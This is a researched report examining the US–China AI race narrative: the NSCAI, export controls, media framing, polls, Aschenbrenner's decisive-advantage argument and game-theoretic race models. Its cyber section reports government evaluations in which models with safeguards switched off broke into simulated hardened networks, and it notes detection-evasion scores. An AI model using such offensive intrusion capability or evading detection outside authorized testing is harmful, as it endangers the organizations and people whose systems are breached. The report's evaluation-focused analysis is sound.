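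Congress then created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) through Section 1051 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019. Congress and the executive branch chose its 15 members. According to FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee appointed Schmidt, by then a technical adviser to Alphabet's board, and the committee's senior Democrat appointed Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Schmidt chaired the commission. The other members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, along with former security officials and academics.

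By February 2021 the prediction had become a possibility. Schmidt (2021), in *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, told a Senate committee that China "could" surpass the United States within the next decade. In the commission's final report, published a week later, Schmidt and Work wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that they took seriously China's *ambition* to do so within a decade, a claim that is much easier to defend. The original dates have not held up. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in 2026 that Chinese models still lagged behind American ones.

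Schmidt and Work, writing for the commission, asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years. They wrote that America "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China".

Some of the recommendations were already law. The defence act for fiscal 2021 had set up a task force on a national research resource that would give academics subsidized computing power. The commission also called for tighter export controls before the government imposed new ones in October 2022. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, reports that Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was one of several people behind the 2022 controls. The government might have imposed them anyway, but Matheny's involvement in both makes the commission's influence plausible.

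Critics focused on the commission's membership. EPIC, a privacy organization, noted that Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defence contracts. It also sued over the commission's meetings, none of which had been open to the public in its first year. CNBC (2022) found that Schmidt had invested in an AI start-up five months after his appointment, the first of a handful of such investments, but saw no indication that he had broken any ethics rules. The commission drew on people from industry by design. The research resource shows how hard it is to separate public and private benefit. Schmidt argued for it by saying that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest breakthroughs. But he also wanted it to run on a federation of cloud platforms, and several of the commissioners' companies sell cloud computing.

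Legislators also helped to frame AI as a security issue, so it would be too simple to say that technology companies captured Congress. Legislators created the commission, instructed it to look at AI in terms of national security and competitiveness, and helped to choose its members. NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* thanks members of Congress and their staff for working closely with the commission, and the agencies that lent it personnel. A commission with "national security" in its name was unlikely to report that AI was mainly a labor issue. This fits Balzacq's view that speaker and audience shape each other, since Congress both set the commission's frame and was its audience.

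### Opposite policies, one race

People who agree that the United States must win the race have drawn opposite conclusions about selling chips to China. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, as saying that the United States must keep "a decisive lead in the AI race". He said this while explaining why China is so eager for American-designed chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2025 that selling those chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country".

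At the same event, Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, disagreed. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that she accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted to get American AI technology "out into the world". Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has called export controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks made the more strategic argument that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

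The companies' positions largely match their businesses. AMD and Nvidia sell chips, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use them. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the turn towards exports partly to American technology executives who had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking abroad. But commercial interest doesn't explain everyone's position. A politician can sincerely believe in the race and favour either policy, because withholding chips makes sense if the goal is AGI, and selling them makes sense if the goal is a world that runs on American technology.

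A similar dispute broke out in July 2026 over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI executives privately warned Washington that Chinese companies were closing the gap by copying American models through distillation. Amid talk of a ban on open models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter opposing restrictions, titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".

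A government that accepts the race narrative therefore still has to decide whether to sell chips or ban open models. But the narrative affects which reasons carry weight, because people who want something from Washington learn to explain how it would help beat China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Arguments that reject the race framing are less likely to persuade people there.

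### How often the press repeats it

CSET researchers tried to measure how often journalists describe AI as a race. Their first study covered more than 4,000 articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. Most uses of the "competition" frame explained the state of the world. Some aimed to change policy, and in the United States these came most often from people in the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Roughly the same groups were involved with the NSCAI. The researchers themselves thought the arms-race narrative "obscures more than it reveals".

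Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale in *Contending Frames*. They searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. To find the competition frame, they looked for "AI" within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "battle". They used other sets of terms to find the frames of killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush.

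The competition frame was the most common of the four, with 1,702 occurrences compared with 688 for the next most common. All four together appeared in only 2.6 percent of the articles about AI. The competition frame appeared in 1.3 percent of those published in 2020, down from a peak in 2015, two years before China's plan. Most articles about AI were items such as financial reports, with no detectable frame.

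The count is rough. It could miss an article that describes a race at length without putting one of the search terms close to "AI", and it might include a press release about a student AI competition. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' announcements, was the largest single source of the competition frame, with 380 occurrences. It and two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, accounted for about 30 percent of the total. So a good part of what looks like media coverage was companies describing themselves, perhaps often as competing with each other rather than with China.

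The study also ends two years before ChatGPT. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covers a later period but measures something different, the morals of news stories. It used language models to extract the moral of 8,924 English-language stories about AI from January 2022 to September 2024. North American stories more often had morals about skepticism and risk, and less often about "competitiveness", than stories from China, India and the Middle East. Much of this difference reflects the more negative tone of North American news in general. Adjusting for tone reduced the gap in cautionary morals from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. Since a story about losing to China could also have a cautionary moral, the results don't show whether talk of a race has grown. They do make it harder to argue that American journalists mostly encourage the race.

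### An experiment and several polls

In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI and tested whether different messages about an arms race would change their minds. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* sets out the experiment, which they published in 2019. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more, while the others also read one of three short news articles:

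- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- An article on the dangers of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

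Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (-0.05). Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist article had no detectable effect, but this is only weak evidence that people are hard to frighten into a race, because everyone in the study, including the comparison group, had just read that a race was beginning. That claim may already have influenced them before they read the nationalist article, and the experiment can't isolate its effect.

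The Musk article's effect is also hard to interpret, because the Hawking article contained the same warning and showed no effect. Three articles and two statements gave six chances to find an effect, so finding only one is modest evidence that a warning about war can reduce support for an arms build-up, at least in 2018 and for the duration of the survey.

More recent polls cover leadership and regulation. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares seven countries. The table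 gives the last question in its original wording and closely paraphrases the others.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Pew Research Center | Which country is more advanced in developing AI? | China 36%, US 12%, about equal 18%, not sure 33% |
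| RAND | How important is it for the US to be the world leader in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest)? | 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more |
| Swartz | Would you prefer stricter rules for AI, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority preferred stricter rules |
| *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" | Agreement was highest in China, the UK and the US |

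RAND asked whether Americans see AI as a domain of competition that the country must win, and concluded that the answer was "a resounding yes". In Pew's survey, fewer than half called leadership very important, but much of the difference may come from the scales. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" answers to the stronger ones brings the total to 77 percent, close to RAND's 72. Neither organization asked what people would give up for leadership, and it is easy to tell a pollster that one's country should come first. Pew also found large differences by party and age. It reported that 54 percent of Republicans but only 34 percent of Democrats thought leadership extremely or very important, and that people over 65 were more than twice as likely to think so as those under 30.

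The Change Research poll did ask about a trade-off between safety and the AI lead, and most voters chose safety. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even when it might mean losing the lead. Swartz gives no percentages, so the size of the majority is unclear. But a year earlier, the firm had similarly found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. Most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. These views are compatible, because a voter can want the country to stay ahead without being willing to give up safety rules to do it.

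Americans are oddly selective about the five claims of the arms-race narrative. They accept that China is a capable rival, and by three to one they think it is ahead, which goes beyond the evidence. Yet most reject the conclusion that matters most to opponents of regulation, that restraint means defeat.

### Whose acceptance counts

These polls suggest that securitization has only half succeeded with the general public, but much of American AI policy needs the consent of far fewer people, many of whom have given it. In January 2025, Axios reporters quoted by Amadori and colleagues described background conversations with senior Biden officials. The officials discussed ethics, misinformation and lost jobs in public, but privately told the reporters that every move aimed to keep China from getting ahead. Officials are still performing to some extent when they brief reporters, but their emphasis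 on the race when speaking unofficially is significant.

Legislators from both parties talk the same way. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, has called for outracing China instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere", as Arbel and Tokson report. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI (2026)* examines Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and finds an "AI nationalism", the view that American companies do necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Both witnesses and senators expressed this view, so it is unclear who was persuading whom.

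The public may matter mainly by not objecting. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which draws on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, uses the term "permissive consensus" for public opinion that leaves governments free to pursue military AI. Campaigners can sometimes turn public opinion into a constraint on governments. Chip controls and Pentagon contracts are remote from most people's lives, so officials can usually decide on them without much public attention.

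Data centres are different because they need land, electricity and the tolerance of their neighbours. Here the industry's allies have promoted the arms-race narrative to the public. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, cites a *WIRED* report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, has suggested that Beijing is trying to persuade Americans not to build data centres. Experts told Capelouto that the idea of China meaningfully driving the opposition was far-fetched.

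Elections give voters another way to object. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its backers evidently think they need more than the agreement of current officials, since voters can replace them.

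## The claim that AI will decide the balance of power

A political fund that campaigns against Chinese "AI superiority" assumes that superiority in AI would make a country superior in other ways. AI could change the *balance of power*, the distribution of military and economic strength among states, in at least four ways. It could improve a state's weapons and command, help it break into rivals' computer networks, or make its economy grow faster than others so that it could afford larger armed forces. It could also speed up AI research, which would strengthen the other three effects.

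AI clearly makes a country stronger, but it may not change the balance of power, because rivals can adopt it too. A lead in AI becomes lasting power only if the leader can use it before others catch up, and if they then can't copy or counter what the leader has built. What this requires depends on how the leader uses AI to gain power.

| Route | How AI would add to a state's power | What must be true for a lead to last |
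|---|---|---|
| Weapons and command | Faster analysis and decisions, and large numbers of cheap drones | The leader's forces reorganize around AI sooner than rivals do, and rivals can't quickly imitate them |
| Offensive cyber operations | Quick, cheap discovery of ways into networks | Attackers find new ways in faster than defenders close the old ones, and rivals don't soon have equally good models |
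| Economic growth | Higher productivity, and so more money for everything else | AI spreads through one economy much faster than through others, for decades |
| AI research | AI systems improve AI, so progress accelerates | The acceleration is large, the methods don't leak, and the results become usable power before rivals react |

### Aschenbrenner's argument, step by step

Leopold Aschenbrenner goes furthest in claiming that AI will settle the balance for good. The argument runs through *Situational Awareness*, and one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, draws the military conclusion. It has five steps:

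1. One country builds AGI before its rivals, perhaps by a couple of years and perhaps only by months.
2. That country puts AI systems to work on AI research. They work day and night in enormous numbers, and vastly superhuman AI follows about a year after AGI, according to a *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum.
3. The leader turns this superintelligence to military research and gets through a century of progress in less than a decade. Robot factories build the resulting weapons in huge quantities.
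4. The leader can now destroy a rival's armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, without heavy losses. This is a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The advantage becomes permanent. A dictator could use it to end any prospect of revolt, while democracies could use it to impose safety rules on everyone else.

Aschenbrenner illustrates the fourth step with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

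Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy needs an extra argument before it applies to China. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, that millions of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. All of this would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The rival would also have some warning, and could hide its weapons better, build more of them, or use them. Experts disagree about whether AI could overcome a nuclear arsenal in this way. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors, which would be nearly the opposite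 of one country becoming dominant.

The argument depends most on the second step. Without automated research, a country that is three months ahead in AI gets each new capability only three months before its rivals. The argument works only if progress becomes so fast that an enormous amount of it happens in a few months.

Aschenbrenner's own figures allow a rough check. A century of military progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which matches the Gulf War. But a lead of three months is worth only two and a half years. For three months to equal the Gulf War gap, progress would have to run at 80 to 120 times its normal speed. (Aschenbrenner says *less* than a decade, so ten is a minimum.)

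Aschenbrenner has a separate argument that even a short lead could be decisive. If AI improves fast enough, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones. The first superintelligences might then win before any factory had built anything, for example by hacking older armed forces and shutting them down. He calls this plausible, not certain. This argument depends even more on the speed of automated research, and it also requires cyberattacks that can disable a whole military.

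Followers can also use the coding agents that Rendall and colleagues see as early signs of automated research, so faster research doesn't by itself widen the lead. To pull away, the leader would need something the followers lack, most obviously computing power, and would have to keep its methods secret. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the automated researcher and start its own "intelligence explosion", perhaps a faster one if it took fewer precautions.

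Aschenbrenner's record as a forecaster doesn't help much in judging this claim. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), checked the essay's dated predictions and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, but nothing has yet tested the military predictions.

### Inventing a technology and learning to use it

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the way armed forces adopt a technology often matters more than who invents it. One of his examples is the aircraft carrier, which the British invented in 1918 and then largely wasted. The Royal Navy was the best in the world with battleships, and it saw carriers as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for them. The Japanese and American navies had less invested in battleships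 and realized that a carrier could be a floating airfield with striking power of its own. Horowitz also cites the Prussian army, which was the first to work out how to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph, though every country in Europe had them at about the same time.

Michael Horowitz's "adoption capacity theory" explains how fast a military innovation spreads by its financial cost and the organizational change it requires. The financial cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether a commercial market exists for it. Organizationally, an innovation is hard to adopt if it changes what an armed force regards as its main job or threatens its senior officers. Software that sorts drone footage is easy to accept because generals' careers don't depend on sorting it by hand. Replacing a few expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones is much harder in an air force run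 by fighter pilots.

Horowitz expects military AI to spread quickly, and the advantage of being first to be small, if it stays close to commercial AI. The leaders could stay ahead for longer if the important uses come out of secret defence research or need more computing power than most countries can afford. As of 2026, the evidence is mixed. Commercial companies build the best models, and Chinese companies give away some very good ones. But US experts think China is several years behind in producing the most advanced chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* (2026), which retells reporting by *The New York Times*.

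He was also writing about narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which could only play Go, and he set superintelligence aside, so his theory doesn't directly refute Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner could reply that a superintelligence would do the engineering, planning and training that make adoption slow. That is a fair point about those tasks, but some of the delay comes from people who resist the change because they would lose by it. Horowitz blames such resistance for the American military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself. More engineering talent would not have overcome that resistance, though fear of losing a war might have.

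Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity favour the country that spreads them most widely, because they raise productivity only after many industries have reorganized around them, which takes decades. He therefore thinks the common view, that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits, is wrong for these technologies. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and to American success in training large numbers of ordinary engineers. On his account, a country's top laboratories matter less than its supply of people who can apply inventions in everyday businesses.

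A technology that spreads slowly can still have a huge effect. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output, and Europe and India had about a quarter each. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. Paul Scharre gives these figures in an article that CNAS (2021) excerpted, and they are probably the best historical evidence that a general-purpose technology can transform the balance of power. But the change took more than a century, and no European country gained its power from a lead of a few months in steam engines.

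If Ding is right, Americans should worry less about how their models rank than about how many people use them well. The country with the best models isn't necessarily the one that uses them most. The Cipher Brief reports that Stanford's AI Index ranked the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates. These figures don't measure how productively people use AI, and adoption alone evidently isn't enough to make a country a great power, since neither Singapore nor the Emirates is about to become one.

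### Leads of months, delays of years

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models mostly compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models. The best closed models are American and the best open ones are mostly Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the engineer Sebastian Raschka counted the days between the release of each leading open model and that of the first public closed model to score at least as well on a fixed index.

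Most of the lags were between two and six months, according to Head Topics' Japanese summary. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a Claude model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3, 29 days later, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The measure therefore fluctuates depending on who released a model last.

Other methods give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months from January to May 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months based on how long a task AI can complete (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, 2026). US experts cited by Hindustan Times put China about six months behind or less.

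These estimates may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Companies can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The estimates also leave out unreleased models in both countries. And a four-month lag represents a larger difference in ability when everyone is progressing faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), guessed that the earlier Kimi K3 was about six months behind, fewer than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

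Still, the trend does not fit Aschenbrenner's argument well. If automated research were already speeding up the leaders more than the rest, the gap should be widening. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. The leaders may pull away later, when AI does more of the research, but the public models of 2026 show no sign of it.

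The Cipher Brief gives some reasons why armed forces take years to absorb AI. Most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war. Under its Pentagon contract, OpenAI provides models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons or equipment that troops carry. The US Army announced a project in March 2026 to develop AI that works with poor communications, but it is at an early stage. Downloadable models do not solve the problem by themselves. The files for one, Kimi K3, take up about 1.56 terabytes, Tom's Hardware reports, and Mozilla's setup for running it lists 64 or more specialized chips.

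Suppose one army has the better model today but needs four years to build it into its command system. A rival gets an equally good model six months later but needs only three years, so it has a working system six months before the first army. In a case like this, adopting a model quickly matters much more than getting it first.

The delay is shorter for some uses of AI than for others. Once an armed force has connected its data and trained its staff, it may be able to replace one model with a better one quite quickly, and a few months' lead would then start to matter. Command is a likely place for this to happen. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect AI to speed up the whole cycle from sensing to response and to determine which options a commander sees. But they warn that an enemy could corrupt the data or manipulate the models,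 which would do more harm to an army that relied more heavily on AI.

### Cyber operations, the hardest case for the sceptics

The arguments about slow adoption are weakest for hacking. A fairly small group of specialists can start using a new model as soon as they have it, without building new factories or fleets or retraining a hundred thousand soldiers. AI's hacking abilities have also grown very quickly.

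In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the simulation and thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

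The models started with network access but no login details, and had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the fictional company's research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Without being told how to do the task, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

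AISI made the task easier than a real attack. It switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections. No human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without the hacking that should have been required. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, called the result a significant step up. But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

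Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, supports Haigh's caution. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. The model scored 52 percent on tasks that involve avoiding detection, against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between those two models, the ability to break in improved a great deal but the ability to stay hidden barely improved, which matters if the target is a military network with people guarding it. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI thinks its own results are "a floor, not a ceiling", and bigger budgets or a human helper would probably improve them.

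The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, has already been trying out Mythos for both defence and attack. Hindustan Times reports that the agency has used the model to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Anthropic has placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models. A former senior official compared giving up Mythos completely to "unilateral disarmament".

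It is unclear whether the NSA has used Mythos in live operations, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that by late June, less than three months after Mythos appeared, an American official had said the model found flaws in classified government systems during an authorized test. An armed force can adopt AI within months, at least for this kind of work.

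The leader also has to keep its advantage. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that recent open models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Fakti reports that AISI expects that open models with abilities like those it saw in Zero Energy may appear in 2027. The advantage from having such a capability exclusively would therefore last about a year at most, unless the leader had something better by then.

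Followers can also do a lot of damage with a model that isn't the best. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks. It did this after the developers had published the fixes but before they had shipped them to users.

A state with a temporary lead in AI could gain a lasting advantage by breaking into a rival's networks and leaving hidden access to use years later. Chinese hackers have already entered American communications and infrastructure networks in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns, and better AI would make such campaigns easier to repeat on a large scale. But the leader can also use the same model to repair its own systems first. Anthropic has said its partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Each repair removes an opportunity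 for every attacker, including the NSA, though many organizations are slow to install repairs and some old systems can't accept them.

John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has said that comparing AI to "digital nuclear weapons" is not misplaced. The comparison exaggerates what the tests have found. A way into a network may stop working as soon as someone notices it, whereas a nuclear warhead works whether or not the enemy knows about it. Aschenbrenner's argument for short leads also requires the power to shut down an army, which is far more than access to a company's research files. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges, more modestly, that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, and unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

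### Which route, and how soon

For the next year or two, the case for cyber operations is the best supported of the four. Government testers have measured the capability, an intelligence agency evidently values it, and a lead of a few months is long enough to use. Such a lead can give a state better intelligence and more ways to disrupt an enemy in a crisis. Nothing so far suggests that it can decide a war between major powers, or that the state ahead in 2026 will still be ahead in 2028 without further work.

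Changes to weapons and command will probably take longer, perhaps a decade or more where armed forces must reorganize. The economic route has the strongest historical evidence but is the slowest. Over several decades it may well matter more than the other two, but a four-month gap between models would hardly affect it. For both of these routes, the argument for hurrying is an argument for adopting AI well, which includes making sure that it works.

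Automated research is the only route on which a lead of a few months might decide the balance of power, and it has the least direct evidence. Nobody can confidently estimate how long it would take, because success would also speed up all the other routes. Aschenbrenner's version would be more credible if the gap between leaders and followers started growing, even on private tests, and if the leaders' extra research produced results outside software, such as weapons that work or factories that build them faster. A country that waited for all of these signs might be too late to respond, which is why some people find the argument persuasive even though they admit it is speculative.

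## How fear of a rival can produce a race

A government persuaded by this argument may start a crash programme before any rival has one. The rival will notice the spending and the new data centres but can't see the intentions behind them, so it may reasonably conclude that it needs a crash programme too. Its response then seems to confirm the original fear, and a race can start even if neither side wants one. This is a *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond.

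In *Killer Apps*, a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article, Paul Scharre argued that falling behind in AI is less of a danger to a country than the perception of a race, which will lead everyone to rush out unsafe systems. If so, a false claim that China is racing might become true once enough American officials acted on it. Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility of an intelligence explosion could set off an intense security dilemma, because such an explosion might produce superintelligence very fast.

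### Two ways to start a race

An invented example shows when a story could have this effect. Two states each decide whether to race for a powerful AI system or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, and the other faces the same choices.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| The state races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, but a state that holds back alone gets nothing. Each state's decision therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, which averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when *p* is 2/3 or more.

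Suppose officials are initially 80 percent confident that the rival will show restraint. Their expected payoff is 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so they hold back. Then a narrative about the rival's ambitions lowers their confidence to 50 percent. The expected payoff is now 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so they race. The rival sees this and races too. Each side ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have received if both had held back, although at first only one side's belief about the other had changed.

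Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma* or *stag hunt*. It has two *Nash equilibria*, mutual restraint and mutual racing. These outcomes are stable because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

If the lone racer's prize rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint whatever the rival does. The trust dilemma has become a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust no longer helps, because even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. Both states therefore race, and each still gets 2.

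A narrative can start a race by changing beliefs about the rival, inflating the perceived prize, or both. If the prize rises to 3.5, restraint requires 80 percent confidence that the rival will also hold back, up from 67 percent. With the original prize, lowering the lone restrainer's payoff from 0 to −4 raises the required confidence from 67 to about 86 percent. A speaker who says that the winner will dominate forever makes victory look better and defeat look worse.

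How to prevent a race depends on whether officials are driven by distrust of Beijing or by belief in an enormous prize. Those who distrust Beijing might change their minds if good evidence showed that China was holding back. Those who believe in the prize would take the same evidence as a reason to hurry, since a rival that isn't racing is easier to beat. They would need to be persuaded that the prize is smaller than they think, or that winning it is more dangerous.

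Researchers disagree about which of these games describes AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number for the intensity of the rivalry. A country that pauses alone to work on safety loses ground, so every country cuts safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster, so safety work can only lower a country's security in the model. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a prospective one. Many politicians may well think this way, but the model would not describe one who took the danger of losing control seriously.

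Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out such a game in *Against racing to AGI*. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to account for how deterrence and cooperation reduce the risks. Mutual restraint is then worth more than racing alone, which makes the game a trust dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and Swoboda (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. None of these models can establish which game governments are actually playing, because their results depend on values the modellers supply.

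### Cutting safety to win

Most formal work on AI races assumes that a race will happen and examines how dangerous it will be. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

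A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

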